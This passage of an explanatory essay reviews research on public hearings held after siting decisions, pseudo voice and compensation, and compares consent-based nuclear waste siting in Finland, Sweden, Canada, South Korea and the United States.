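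Better engineering can answer some of the physical objections. Applied Digital says its cooling system will recirculate water, so it will need less. Other objections would remain whatever a developer offered a town. Bernard notes that some activists oppose data centers because they oppose AI itself. They would have little reason to accept even a well-run search for a site. Officials in Independence County banned data centers because of concerns about water, although there was no proposal to keep secret.

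## Does a hearing held after the decision make people accept it?

Officials in Boyce held their town hall after they had approved the data center, and the crowd booed. The booing doesn't prove the meeting made things worse, because nobody knows how residents would have reacted without one. The hearings on Yucca Mountain raise the same problem, since each community went through only one process.

Psychologists can test this by giving similar people the same decision and varying who gets to speak, and when. They call the chance to state one's views to the decision-maker "voice". In most of their experiments, people prefer having voice, but the results conflict on what happens when it can't change the decision.

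### Speaking after the goal was fixed

The closest laboratory equivalent of a late hearing is an experiment that Lind, Kanfer and Earley reported in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). They gave students a work goal, asked how fair the procedure for setting it had been, and analyzed 179 students' answers. Some students had no say, some gave their views before the experimenter settled the goal, and some gave their views only after the experimenter told them it would not change.

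On a five-point scale, students with no say in their goal rated the fairness of the procedure at 2.43 on average. Those who spoke after the goal was set, too late to change it, rated it at 3.15, and those who spoke beforehand rated it at 3.70. Speaking afterward therefore raised the rating by 0.72 points, a little more than half of the 1.27-point gain from speaking beforehand.

This is surprising, since the students who spoke after the decision apparently had nothing to gain. But 3.15 is close to the middle of the scale, so the late hearing seems to have moved students from thinking the procedure somewhat unfair to being roughly neutral about it.

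The experiment is less informative about the value of speaking early. Students who spoke beforehand also saw the goal fall from 12 to 10, so their extra 0.55 points could have come from either speaking early or getting the lower goal. Separating the two effects would require another group of students who spoke early and got no reduction. They would resemble residents who attend a hearing while the choice of site is still open and then lose, which must happen to many people even in an honest consultation.

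Rating a procedure as fair is also different from accepting its result. A defendant can believe that the judge listened carefully and still appeal.

### Why would late voice help at all?

Terwel's doctoral thesis, *Origins and consequences of public trust* (2009), sets out the two usual explanations for why people want to speak. The instrumental explanation is that speaking may get them a better outcome. The relational explanation is that being invited to speak suggests that the person in charge respects them. Students who spoke after the decision should have had only the relational reason to care. Lind and colleagues found that the students' sense of control explained some but not all of the effect of voice, which fits this account.

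The late speakers may still have hoped to influence the outcome. *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* (Hildreth, Moore and Blader, 2014) cites earlier research in which people who spoke after a decision often thought they might still affect the outcome in some way. If Lind and colleagues' students thought so too, part of the benefit came from false hope and might have disappeared once they learned they had no influence.

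Hildreth and colleagues tested how voice affects hope. They gave 129 students five minutes to list uses for a cardboard box and promised $5 to the more creative half. The experimenter said that participants normally explain why their ideas are creative. Some students then wrote this explanation, while others learned that the experimenter was skipping it and wrote about their hometowns instead.

Before hearing the results, the students who had made their case were more confident of winning than those who had not, by about two thirds of a standard deviation. But only half of the students could win, so letting everyone explain could not improve everyone's odds. Hildreth and colleagues conclude that these raised expectations account for only part of the effect of voice on perceived fairness.

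A siting hearing may raise hopes in the same way. Residents prepare a statement, deliver it to an official who takes notes, and go home thinking their side has a better chance than before. If they then learn that the site was already settled, they may be more disappointed than if there had been no hearing.

People may benefit from a chance to speak even if they don't use it. *Action or opportunity*, a laboratory study of 100 undergraduates, found that having the opportunity to speak predicted how fair they thought the procedure was, but actually speaking did not. The number of comments an agency collects is therefore a poor guide to how fairly people feel it has treated them. How they interpret the invitation seems to matter more, and they may interpret it very differently if they think nobody will listen.

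### When the developer ignores what people say

Pseudo voice is a chance to speak offered by a decision maker who does not consider what people say. *It matters to be heard* (ter Mors and van Leeuwen, 2023) reports two survey experiments that tested it with energy projects. In the first, 395 Dutch participants imagined living in a town near a developer's planned project to capture carbon dioxide and use or store it. In the second, 240 British participants imagined the same for an onshore wind project.

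Some participants read that residents could give their opinions and that the developer considered them. Others read that residents could give their opinions but the developer did not consider them, or that residents had no chance to speak.

Ter Mors and van Leeuwen found that participants accepted the project more readily when the developer considered residents' views. They attribute this to participants seeing the procedure as fairer and trusting the developer more. Asking for residents' views and then ignoring them, known as pseudo voice, could be as damaging as not asking.

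This finding is compatible with the earlier experiment, in which late voice was clearly better than none, because the two studies varied different things. Lind and colleagues varied when students spoke, and the experimenter told the late speakers frankly that the goal was already fixed. Ter Mors and van Leeuwen varied whether the developer paid attention, which a decision maker can do or fail to do both before and after making a choice. At a hearing on a settled site, residents may speak too late and also be ignored, and those who see that the hearing has come too late have good reason to suspect that nobody is listening.

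The Dutch and British studies found pseudo voice no better than silence, but they could have missed a small benefit or a little extra harm. If the groups were equal in size, the Dutch study would usually have detected a difference of about a third of a standard deviation, and the British study one of just under half a standard deviation.

The participants were also imagining a town, and they read a statement of whether the developer considered residents' views. Real residents have to work this out from the developer's conduct, and they may be unable to tell a developer who listens carefully but explains nothing from one who ignores everybody.

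In Universiteit Leiden's *Navigating the Energy Transition* (2023), Ter Mors says communities often feel that developers consult them as "window-dressing". She recommends that developers show how they considered residents' input and keep giving feedback. The advice is sensible but goes beyond her experiments, which did not compare different kinds of feedback.

Walker and Baxter's Canadian survey provides some support from real wind farms, where influence over the outcome also mattered more than the chance to take part.

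### Listening to only one side

Most people affected by a large project never attend a hearing. They learn from the news who attended, and may judge the developer by that. Terwel, Harinck and colleagues (2010) studied this kind of reaction in three experiments about carbon capture and storage, with students as participants. Terwel's thesis describes the experiments in detail.

In the first experiment, 40 students read about a board advising the national government on whether to use the technology. Some read that the board had invited both environmental groups and industrial organizations to give their opinions, and others that it had invited neither. The students rated the board's procedure and trustworthiness, learned whether it had recommended the technology, and then rated how far they accepted its advice. The second experiment, with 80 students, followed the same steps but compared a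 board that heard both sides with boards that heard only one. All ratings were on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Whom the board heard | Fairness | Trust | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Both sides | 5.26 | 4.71 | 5.62 |
| First | Neither | 3.61 | 3.82 | 4.61 |
| Second | Both sides | 4.82 | 4.55 | 5.54 |
| Second | Environmental groups only | 3.02 | 3.72 | 4.59 |
| Second | Industry only | 2.96 | 3.52 | 4.54 |

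In each experiment, hearing both sides raised acceptance by about one point, a large effect (roughly 0.8 standard deviations in the first experiment). The effect did not depend on whether the board favored or opposed the technology, and accounting for the students' own views did not change it.

Students trusted a board that heard only one side about as little as one that heard nobody, though this comparison is rough because the results come from two experiments. They did not trust the board more when it heard only environmental groups than when it heard only industry, although Terwel notes that the Dutch public tends to trust environmental groups more on this subject. Students seem to have cared more about equal treatment than about whether the board heard a group they favored. If Nevadans reacted similarly, they probably had less trust in one Yucca Mountain hearing because the nuclear industry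 supplied most of the early speakers.

Trust in the board explains part of the effect. When Terwel took trust into account, the standardized link between procedure and acceptance fell from 0.39 to 0.22 in the first experiment and from 0.36 to 0.28 in the second. This evidence is weaker than the main result, which rests on randomly assigned procedures. Terwel could not assign trust at random, so students who trusted the board may have differed in other ways that also made them accept its advice.

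The experiments were small, and none of the students expected to have carbon dioxide stored under their homes. The board also consulted before it gave its advice, so the experiments did not test late hearings. But the students in the first two experiments read only that the board had let the groups speak, not whether it had considered what they said. The students apparently assumed that it had. When Ter Mors and van Leeuwen told some participants that the developer had ignored residents, the advantage of voice disappeared.

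### The frustration effect

If the process seems rigged, people who spoke may end up angrier than if nobody had asked them. The psychologist Robert Folger named this the frustration effect. His claim is stronger than ter Mors and van Leeuwen's finding that pseudo voice could be as bad as silence. Their participants knew that the developer was ignoring residents, so this knowledge evidently does not always produce the frustration effect.

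Part of the explanation may be a theory that Folger (1987) applies to employees' performance reviews in *Distributive and Procedural Justice in the Workplace*. He argues that people resent a bad outcome most when they can imagine a better one and somebody's improper conduct prevented it. He describes an experiment in which people lost a competition for a reward after an unjustified change in procedure. Those who believed they would have won under a fair scoring procedure were significantly more resentful than those who believed they would have lost anyway, although both groups had experienced the same unfairness.

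Coming close to success also makes it easier to imagine. Folger cites a study in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people about two travelers who reached the airport 30 minutes after their flights were due to leave. One traveler's flight had left on time, while the other's was delayed and had left five minutes before they arrived. Of the people asked, 96 percent thought the second traveler would be more upset.

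A hearing held after the decision could make residents resent it. Inviting them to make their case encourages them to imagine winning, and Hildreth and colleagues' experiment suggests that it also makes winning seem more likely. If they then discover that the choice was already settled, they have a better outcome in mind and someone to blame for its loss, which are the two conditions for resentment in Folger's theory. People who never had a hearing may also be angry. Folger thought that employees with no voice in their reviews would often imagine the better rating they might have earned by speaking.

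The theory implies that people will most resent discovering that a consultation was a pretense when they think a real one would have gone their way. Yucca Mountain fits this well, because the comparison of sites was never finished and Nevadans could believe that it would have led to a site in another state.

### Why are real hearings so much angrier?

Late voice made students think a procedure was fairer, yet late hearings on waste sites and power plants met great hostility. The results differ partly because the two kinds of evidence measure different things. Lind and colleagues compared a late hearing with none, while observers in Nevada saw how angry people were after a late hearing. Those people might have been even angrier without one. There had been no consultation at all before the mass protest at Scanzano Jonico, for example.

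The stakes are also much higher outside the laboratory. A student with an unwelcome goal has some extra work to do, whereas a family living next to a proposed waste site may fear for its health and the value of its house. A slightly better opinion of the procedure is unlikely to outweigh those fears. *An integrative framework* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) argues that researchers cannot study the effects of procedures and outcomes separately, because how much a fair procedure matters depends on how favorable the outcome is. A gain of 0.72 points in an experiment on work goals is therefore weak evidence of how much a late hearing would help at a reactor site.

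Honesty probably matters too. Lind and colleagues' experimenter told people who spoke after the goal was set that it would not change, but the energy secretary in Nevada and the power company at Sears Island described their decisions as still open. ClimateXChange's *Public perceptions of carbon capture and storage*, a report on Scotland, advises developers to be honest about every aspect of their projects, including the risks.

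At an honest late hearing, officials would begin by saying that the site is fixed, explaining why, and listing what residents can still change. That is closer to what the students experienced. Some residents would probably respond by skipping the hearing and hiring a lawyer. Honesty might still work better than pretending the decision is open, but neither Lind and colleagues' experiment nor ter Mors and van Leeuwen's tests this directly. A proper test would separately vary when people speak, what they learn about the state of the decision, and whether anyone considers their views.

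Honesty about timing isn't enough if officials withhold something else, as they did with the environmental study in Boyce.

Residents also have more experience with official procedures than students have with an experimenter they meet once. Folger suggests that people judge a procedure more by the results it usually produces than by a single result. Losing every time is stronger evidence of an unfair hearing than losing once. Suppose, as an invented example, that an honest consultation changes the plan one time in three. A resident who has seen one consultation change nothing has learned little, because two in three honest consultations would end that way. The chance of ten honest consultations in a row changing nothing is less than 2 percent, so a resident who has seen that happen has good reason to think they were not honest.

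This could explain why a late hearing works on people new to the process but not on those who have been through several. It would also mean that a company that arrives with an open mind may face people who have learned from earlier companies not to believe it.

People in a siting dispute also have more time to discover a pretense than participants in an experiment do. An experiment usually ends before participants can investigate the experimenter, and the researchers then explain what they did. A siting dispute lasts for years, and opponents can request documents and question officials in court. Even people who left a hearing satisfied may change their minds after reading those documents. ClimateXChange similarly writes of carbon storage in Scotland that public support can change over time and that accepting one project does not mean accepting the next.

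People choose whether to attend a real hearing, whereas experimenters randomly assign people to speak or stay silent. Liu (2022) surveyed opinion about two planned wind parks in the Netherlands and found that opponents were more willing than supporters to take part in decisions. Officials who judge a town's opinion by its hearings will therefore probably overestimate the opposition. They could also make the opposite mistake and dismiss everyone who attends as unrepresentative, including those with a good argument.

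Field studies have not yet settled how much these explanations matter. Wilson, in a master's thesis at the University of Groningen, notes that few studies have compared how acceptable people find a policy when the public has different amounts of power over it. Miguel, Robaina and colleagues (2026), in *Public participation, institutional trust, and distributive justice in wind and solar projects*, examine trust, participation, transparency and perceived impacts together. Such research has the advantage of studying residents and actual projects. But developers who consult well may also offer better projects, and it is hard to separate the effects of the two without assigning consultations at random.

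### The risk of abuse

Lind and colleagues warned that the effect they found in their experiment could be abused. If speaking makes people think a procedure is fairer, even when they cannot change the decision, an authority or developer can hold a late hearing to improve its reputation without giving anything up.

Candor reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. An official can truthfully say that the site is fixed, listen politely, and leave residents feeling better about a plant that should never have been built there. The residents' higher ratings of the procedure wouldn't show whether the site was good or whether anyone should have chosen it without them.

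For this reason, acceptance is a doubtful measure of whether a hearing succeeded. Stephanides (2025) proposes trying to make society more responsive to the public instead of making the public more accepting. Judging a hearing this way would mean looking at what the developer changed and the reasons it gave for leaving the rest alone. Letting people talk would not be enough, but a developer with a settled site could still do fairly well if it moved an access road or reduced the noise.

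A company that expects to build in a town only once is probably the most tempted to win acceptance with a hearing that can't change the decision. It needs residents to stay calm only until it has its permits, and the plant may be running by the time they find out that the hearing made no difference.

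## What does consent-based siting change, and has it worked?

Under consent-based siting, residents can end a project in their town, so the developer has to persuade them. This power to refuse is one of several changes reformers have proposed, each to correct a particular fault in decide-announce-defend.

| Part of the reform | How it works | Fault it is meant to correct |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteering | The developer publishes its requirements and waits for communities to come forward | Residents hear of a project only after someone has picked their town |
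| Several live sites | The developer studies more than one place until late in the search | The alternatives exist only on paper |
| Staged commitments | The community agrees to one step at a time, such as a desk study, then drilling | A town has to accept or fight the whole project at once |
| Funds for independent advice | The developer or the state pays for experts whom the community chooses | All the experts work for the developer |
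| Negotiated benefits | The two sides bargain over payments and safeguards | The region gains while the neighbors bear the costs |
| Right of withdrawal, or veto | The community can leave or refuse up to a stated point | Opponents can only delay the project |

A right of withdrawal lets a community leave the siting process at any stage without giving a reason, while a veto is a single formal refusal, usually late in the process. Both rights expire, because nobody would spend billions on tunnels that a new town council could close the next year.

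A developer can let towns refuse with much less risk if it considers several sites at once. As an invented example, suppose each town has a 30 percent chance of agreeing. A developer with one site has a 70 percent chance of failing. With five sites, the chance that every town refuses is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 percent, so the developer has an 83 percent chance of finding a host. This calculation assumes that towns decide independently, but real towns watch each other, and a loud refusal in one can lead others to refuse.

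Whether volunteering shows a community's consent also depends on who volunteers. In 2007 the mayor of Toyo, a small town in Japan, applied without the town council's support for a first study of the area as a nuclear waste site, and lost office to an opponent of the plan within months.

### Massachusetts, 1980

Massachusetts tried negotiated benefits without a veto in its hazardous waste siting law, which took effect in 1980. The ideas came largely from O'Hare, Bacow and Sanderson. By their own account, two of them worked for the state while it was developing the law, and the third joined the siting council that the law created.

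Their theory was that a worthwhile plant produces enough benefit to pay its neighbors for the harm it does. Suppose a plant is worth $20 million to its developer and customers and does $6 million of harm to the people nearby. Any payment between those two figures leaves both sides better off, so a town that can bargain has a reason to say yes. If talks fail because even the largest payment the developer can afford is too small, that is evidence that the plant is probably a bad idea.

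Under the *Massachusetts Hazardous Waste Facility Siting Act*, a developer first gives notice that it intends to build. Briefing sessions and a preliminary report on the project's effects follow. The town forms a local assessment committee, which can get grants for technical help and negotiates a siting agreement with the developer. If the talks reach an impasse, the dispute goes to arbitration.

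According to a National Academies review of compensation laws, eight states combined payments with state preemption, while four, including Massachusetts, shared authority with the host community. But the Massachusetts law limited the grounds on which a town could keep a plant out.

Several companies proposed plants in the 1980s. More than a decade after the law passed, none had built one under it.

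The arbitration clause was probably a major reason for this. A town that negotiated was discussing the terms on which it would take the plant, and if it held out, an arbitrator could set those terms. Residents who did not want the plant on any terms therefore had good reason not to negotiate. The decision in *Town of Warren v. Hazardous Waste Facility Site Safety Council*, the town's suit against the siting council, quotes the law's purpose, which was "to immediately encourage and expedite" the development of waste plants. Towns could reasonably doubt that a council with that mission would protect them from a bad plant.

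The law also left the first step of decide-announce-defend in place, so the town's first choice was how to respond to a company that had already chosen it. O'Hare and colleagues focused on what happens after somebody has identified a technically acceptable site, since they knew of no project that had failed because engineers could not find a good location.

Developers and the state could also manage without an agreement. Companies that produced hazardous waste could ship it to other states or produce less of it, so nobody had to keep raising the offer until a town accepted.

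### Does money buy consent?

The Massachusetts law assumed that offering people money would make them more willing to accept a plant, or at least no less willing. The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee found in Switzerland that it made people less willing. In 1993 they surveyed residents of Wolfenschiessen, a village that was a candidate site for storing low-level and intermediate-level nuclear waste. They asked whether people would accept the store, then asked the same people again, adding that parliament would pay every resident of the host community.

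Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports that 50.8 percent of 305 residents were willing to accept the store without payment, but only 24.6 percent were willing with payment, a net loss of about 80 people. The size of the offer, up to $8,700 per person, made no difference. In a second survey, of 206 residents, support fell from 41.0 percent to 27.4 percent.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argue that money crowded out a sense of duty. A resident may agree to take the nation's waste because somebody has to, but once offered money, the resident starts to ask whether it is enough. When the researchers asked about another possible explanation, that people took the payment as a sign of danger, few respondents made the connection.

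In the surveys, Wolfenschiessen residents disliked the offer of a hypothetical payment that parliament would set. The village later negotiated annual payments with the developer, and in 1994 a clear majority of its voters backed the project. Voters in the surrounding canton, Nidwalden, narrowly rejected it the next year.

Offering money did less harm in Nevada, but it didn't measurably help. Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990), in *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada*, surveyed 1,001 Nevadans and 1,201 people nationwide and found that an offer of annual payments did not significantly reduce opposition to a local repository. Nevadans' willingness to accept Yucca Mountain depended on how serious they thought the risk to future generations was and whether they trusted the Department of Energy to run the site safely, and payments address neither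 concern.

In *Panik, Protest und Paralyse*, Oberholzer-Gee, Frey and colleagues (1995) found that a fair procedure mattered most to Swiss residents who might be affected. A large majority approved of giving the affected community authority over the decision. Procedures with elements of an auction were unpopular, which is a problem for reformers who want towns to compete for a facility.

### The Facility Siting Credo

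By 1990 American researchers had seen enough failures to write general advice. Academics and officials met that year at the National Workshop on Facility Siting, and Howard Kunreuther, Lawrence Susskind and Thomas Aarts turned the results into a short pamphlet, *The Facility Siting Credo*. Susskind had also led the first year of the MIT project behind the Massachusetts law, so the pamphlet was partly a second attempt by some of the same people.

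It has 14 principles. Several cover the bargain Massachusetts had tried to arrange, such as making the host community better off and guaranteeing strict safety standards. Others cover steps the Massachusetts law had mostly skipped. Everyone should first agree that doing nothing is unacceptable, and affected people should be able to review the criteria for choosing a site. The developer should look for volunteers and keep several options open throughout, partly so that no town feels singled out or gains too much bargaining power.

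To answer the charge that payments are bribes, the pamphlet proposes that the developer establish in public that the facility is needed before asking for volunteers. The developer should also guarantee that any site will meet basic technical and environmental standards, and promise that the benefits will go to the whole community instead of a few individuals. The Swiss survey came three years later and did not test any of these conditions separately.

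The developer of a landfill in Charles City, Virginia, paid $5 for every ton of waste the landfill received. The money, about $1 million a year, lowered property taxes and helped rebuild the schools. In Idaho, a company got permission to turn two old missile silos into small waste sites because the state could shut them down if the risks proved too high.

The pamphlet's best example of volunteering is a hazardous waste plant in Alberta, Canada. More than six communities were interested at one stage, and 79 percent of voters in the winning town, Swan Hills, supported the plant. One losing community ran a newspaper advertisement saying it should have won. The plant opened in 1987 and later cost Alberta's taxpayers hundreds of millions of dollars in subsidies. Finding a willing town had solved the siting problem, but the province had overestimated how much waste there would be to treat.

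Some of the principles conflict. The pamphlet says that no single place should get too many unwanted facilities, even if it is willing to take them. But the most likely volunteer for a nuclear waste site is often a town that already has a reactor.

Kunreuther, Fitzgerald and Aarts (1993) tested the principles in *Siting Noxious Facilities*. They surveyed people involved in 29 attempts to site waste facilities in the United States and Canada, some successful and some not. The questionnaires asked how closely each attempt had followed the principles, and the researchers determined independently whether it had succeeded.

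Trust between the developer and the host community was important to success. Attempts were most likely to succeed if the community thought that the design was appropriate and that the facility met its needs. Public participation also mattered, especially when it encouraged people to see the facility as the best way to meet those needs. The researchers are more cautious about having communities volunteer, an approach they say "holds promise".

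The researchers call their ranking of the principles preliminary, and 29 cases are too few to rank 14 principles with confidence. Cases that followed one principle probably followed several, so it is difficult to tell which ones helped. The respondents also knew how their case had ended, which may have affected how they remembered it. They may remember trusting the developer more than they did at the time if they got a landfill they can live with, or less if they defeated one.

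### Finland: Eurajoki

Finland has come closest to opening a repository for spent fuel, and it gave the host municipality an absolute veto. The search began in the early 1980s with a survey of the whole country, followed by drilling at five sites. A 1987 law required the council of the chosen municipality to agree before the government could approve a repository in principle.

By the late 1990s four candidate sites were left: Eurajoki and Loviisa, which had nuclear power plants, and Kuhmo and Äänekoski, which did not. Posiva, the company the plants' owners had set up to dispose of their spent fuel, prepared one environmental assessment covering all four. In 1999 it applied to build the repository at Olkiluoto, the island in Eurajoki where the reactors stand.

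Eurajoki's council had a policy against hosting a repository until the mid-1990s. It then began to see the project as a source of tax revenue, and Posiva agreed to lease an old manor house from the municipality and to lend it money for a new home for the elderly. In January 2000 the council voted 20 to 7 in favor. Parliament ratified the decision in May 2001 by 159 votes to 3.

The National Academies' *Examples of Stakeholder Input in Repository Development* attributes Finland's success at least partly to keeping several sites under consideration during talks with the affected communities. It also notes that decisions became "effectively non-negotiable" once the government ratified them, unless a technical or safety concern required another look. Eurajoki therefore had real power until 2000 but has had very little since.

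The remaining steps took 25 years. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that the government granted the operating license in October 2026, the first in the world for a spent fuel repository. The license allows Posiva to bury up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters, which should take until the 2120s. The safety regulator still has to inspect the facility, Onkalo, before any fuel goes in. Posiva has given no detailed schedule, though Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026) predicts that disposal will begin in the first half of 2027.

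### Sweden: Östhammar

Sweden began seeking volunteer municipalities after protesters drove drilling crews away from several places in the 1980s. In 1992 SKB, the nuclear industry's waste company, wrote to every municipality and asked whether it wanted a feasibility study, which meant research on paper with no drilling. Two small municipalities in the far north, Storuman and Malå, agreed. Both held referendums when the studies were done, and SKB left each after its voters rejected further work, with 71 percent against in Storuman in 1995 and 54 percent against in Malå in 1997.

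SKB then concentrated on places with or near nuclear facilities. Some of these also dropped out, and SKB drilled at the remaining two, Oskarshamn and Östhammar. The national fund for nuclear waste paid for the municipalities to hire their own staff and experts. County-level forums brought together the power companies, regulators and local politicians. According to the National Academies account, discussions there shaped the order of the reports, hearings and decisions that followed.

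In 2009, SKB chose Forsmark, in Östhammar, where the rock was drier and had fewer fractures. Shortly before, the industry had promised the two municipalities up to 2 billion kronor for local development. Three quarters would go to the one that did not get the repository, because the other would get the jobs. This split also made the payment hard to see as a bribe for taking the waste.

Östhammar's council did not hold its final vote until 13 October 2020. NucNet's *Municipality approves repository plans paving way for gov't go-ahead* (2020) reports 38 votes in favor, 7 against and 3 abstentions. In its announcement, Östhammars kommun described the vote as a decision not to use its veto. Earlier that year, 82 percent of respondents to the municipality's annual poll had supported the plan, according to the British government's news story *Swedish community votes 'yes' for a Geological Disposal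 Facility*.

The scientific argument was still going on. In 2018 an environmental court had told the government that SKB needed stronger evidence that its copper canisters would resist corrosion. The municipality had cancelled a referendum planned for March of that year. *Östhammars community tells the government they accept the repository for spent fuel*, an account by the critical environmental group MKG, says some councillors asked in 2020 why they could not wait for the review of a long-running experiment. After voting, the council could no longer refuse if the results were bad, and had to rely on the regulator and the courts.

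The Swedish government approved a used fuel repository in January 2022, according to World Nuclear News' *Swedish government gives go-ahead for used fuel repository*. SKB broke ground at Forsmark in January 2025. In June 2026 the government approved the next stage of the industry's research program, according to Regeringskansliet's *Regeringen godkänner fortsatt program för slutförvar* (2026).

Sweden's government can override a municipality's veto if a waste facility is of the greatest national importance and no other site would be more suitable. It never had to decide whether to use this power against Östhammar.

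### Canada: Ignace and Wabigoon Lake

Canada's search for a nuclear waste site has produced the clearest example of a host community without a reactor. In 2010 the Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO), which the nuclear industry funds, invited communities to come forward, and twenty-two asked to learn more. Over the next decade the NWMO narrowed the search to two areas, both in Ontario. One was near Ignace, a town of about 1,200 people in the northwest of the province, and the other was in South Bruce, a farming municipality near a large nuclear plant.

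Each area needed the agreement of a First Nation as well as a municipality. In April 2024, 77 percent of voters in Ignace supported continuing, and the council formally agreed in July. South Bruce held a referendum that October, and the yes side won by 78 votes, 51.2 percent to 48.8 percent. Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, whose territory includes the site near Ignace, voted in November to continue. The NWMO chose that site on 28 November.

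Wabigoon Lake said it had voted to allow more detailed study of the site, not to approve the repository. It will also conduct its own regulatory review alongside the federal one. The repository had no construction license in late 2026, and the NWMO does not expect to open it before the 2040s.

As at Kimba, there is a dispute over who counts as part of the host community. The site is about 40 kilometers west of Ignace, outside the town's limits, and Ignace will receive about C$170 million over the life of the project. Eagle Lake First Nation considers the site part of its territory and went to court because the NWMO had not treated it as a host. Other communities along the transport route had no vote.

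### South Korea before and after a vote

South Korea offers a rare comparison within one country because it changed its siting method after a disastrous attempt in Buan county, on the west coast. The government had been failing to find a waste site since the 1980s. In July 2003 the head of Buan offered the island of Wido despite the county council's opposition, and the government accepted within two weeks. Many islanders had supported the plan because they expected cash, which the government then ruled out.

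Residents of Buan held nightly candlelight protests and kept their children out of school. In September a crowd beat the county head badly enough to hospitalize him, and the government sent in thousands of police. Citizens' groups organized their own referendum in February 2004. Turnout was 72 percent, and about 92 percent of those who voted said no. The government gave up the site.

South Korea then changed the rules. Under a 2005 law, the host would receive 300 billion won (about $290 million at the time), a fee for each drum of waste and the headquarters of the state nuclear company. The law also required a local referendum. Four places applied and voted on 2 November 2005, and the site went to the one with the highest share of yes votes.

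| Place | Voted yes |
|---|---|
| Gyeongju | 89.5% |
| Gunsan | 84.4% |
| Yeongdeok | 79.3% |
| Pohang | 67.5% |

Support was far higher than in Buan, even though Gunsan is only a short way up the coast. But the government had changed the waste and the benefits as well as the procedure. The plan for Buan had included spent fuel storage, while the new site would take only low-level and intermediate-level waste, and the law barred spent fuel storage from the same area. The benefits were also larger and more certain. We can't tell from these votes how much of the support came from each of the right to refuse, the money and the safer waste.

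The voting had problems too. Officials campaigned for a yes vote, and an unusually large share of the ballots were absentee votes, which critics said officials had collected improperly. The rock at Gyeongju turned out to be weaker and wetter than expected, and the repository opened in 2015, years late. A competition that picks the most enthusiastic town will find the best rock only by luck, unless every town has first passed a demanding technical test.

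Gyeongju's voters embraced the kind of auction that Swiss respondents disliked. They may simply have liked the prize. Each town in the contest could also vote no without losing anything it already had, an option the Swiss payment question lacked.

### The United States

American officials first sought volunteers in the early 1990s, when a federal negotiator offered grants to places willing to consider storing spent fuel. Krahn and colleagues present case studies of four volunteers: San Juan County in Utah, Fremont County in Wyoming, Wayne County in Iowa and the Mescalero Apache Tribe in New Mexico. The governors of Utah and Wyoming stopped San Juan and Fremont counties from going further, so a county's consent was not enough without the state's.

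President Obama's administration set up the Blue Ribbon Commission on America's Nuclear Future in 2010, while it was abandoning Yucca Mountain. In January 2012, the commission recommended a consent-based approach. The Regulatory Review's *Howard Kunreuther and the Facility Siting Credo* traces most of this recommendation to the 1990 pamphlet. The commission's proposed process would adapt to new information, and the federal government would sign legally enforceable agreements with the host state, tribes and local communities. Affected communities could refuse a site and would have some control over one they accepted.

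The Department of Energy published a draft process in 2017 and a revised one in 2023, more than a decade after the commission reported. It funded 12 groups to study consent-based siting and talk to communities about it. The department said that communities could help choose the siting criteria, receive money to take part, and withdraw. It was looking for temporary storage sites for spent fuel and had not yet asked for volunteers.

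Federal law does not let the Department of Energy build an interim store for spent nuclear fuel until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has licensed a permanent repository. With Yucca Mountain stalled, Congress would have had to change the law before the department could build a store, even in a community that had agreed to host one.

In early 2025 the department renamed the program "collaboration-based siting", according to Krahn and colleagues. The new name doesn't by itself take away anyone's right to withdraw, but it implies less than "consent" did, because a town can collaborate on a project it has no power to refuse. After 14 years, the commission's recommendation had led to guidance documents and grants but no site, so the American record tells us more about political will than about whether consent works.

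### Would these towns have agreed anyway?

Finland, Sweden and South Korea all ended up with sites beside existing reactors, which suggests a simpler explanation for their success than consent-based siting. People in a reactor town know workers at the plant, depend on its taxes and already live near its spent fuel. Surveys in Finland in the late 1990s found that about three in five residents of Eurajoki and Loviisa would accept a repository, compared with well under half in the two candidate municipalities without reactors. The two northern Swedish municipalities that volunteered had no nuclear industry, and both turned the repository down.

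An existing nuclear industry seems to make agreement much more likely, but familiarity cannot be the whole explanation. Gunsan and Pohang had no reactors and voted yes by large margins, and neither Ignace nor Wabigoon Lake has one. Nirex lost at Sellafield, which had not volunteered, even though thousands of local people worked in the nuclear industry.

Trust in the authorities may matter as much as the procedure. Posiva's chief executive credited the Finnish license partly to "the stability of the society". The Finnish regulator gave people reason to trust it by taking more than four years to review the application, while the government repeatedly extended its deadline. Nevadans had a very different experience of federal agencies, and a veto alone probably would not have made them trust the Department of Energy. But the process may have created some of the trust in Finland and Sweden. SKB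 was unpopular when it was drilling without permission in the 1980s, and it became more credible after it left Storuman and Malå as promised.

Geology also helped. Finland and Sweden sit largely on very old, hard bedrock, which at Onkalo is 1.9 billion years old. When many places have acceptable rock, a developer can accept refusals from several towns and still have other sites to consider. This is harder in a country with only a few suitable areas, and a town that knows it has the only good site can refuse or ask for almost anything.

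No country has randomly assigned towns to one method or the other, so researchers cannot fully separate these explanations. Finland and Sweden both had reactor towns, respected regulators, suitable rock and a local veto. The reactor towns probably explain where the sites ended up, but the veto better explains why the process survived refusals elsewhere, because a town that could withdraw had no need to block roads or sue.

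Consent-based siting has been slow. Finland took more than 40 years to open its repository, and Sweden will probably take about as long. But developers lost little when communities refused. Storuman's voters ended the project there about three years after SKB's first letter, before SKB had drilled any holes. By contrast, Germany spent decades and well over a billion euros at Gorleben before it ruled the site out.

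## Can a consent process also follow a settled choice?

A community that can refuse a facility has real power, but only over the proposal it receives. By then, a government may have decided to build, engineers may have chosen the technology, and a governor or mayor may have offered the land. Officials can truthfully call such a process voluntary even when the choices residents cared about were made before anyone asked them. This happened in West Virginia in 2026, where the state government volunteered.

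### The nuclear campuses of 2026

The federal invitation that Nevada ignored went out on January 28, 2026. It was for a Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campus, a single site for making nuclear fuel, reprocessing it after use and disposing of the waste. In its *Request for Information* (2026), the Department of Energy asked each state what it would be willing to host, what it would contribute and what it would need in return. Answers were due on April 1. A state could write a bid in those nine weeks, but it could hardly hold proper meetings in every place the bid might name.

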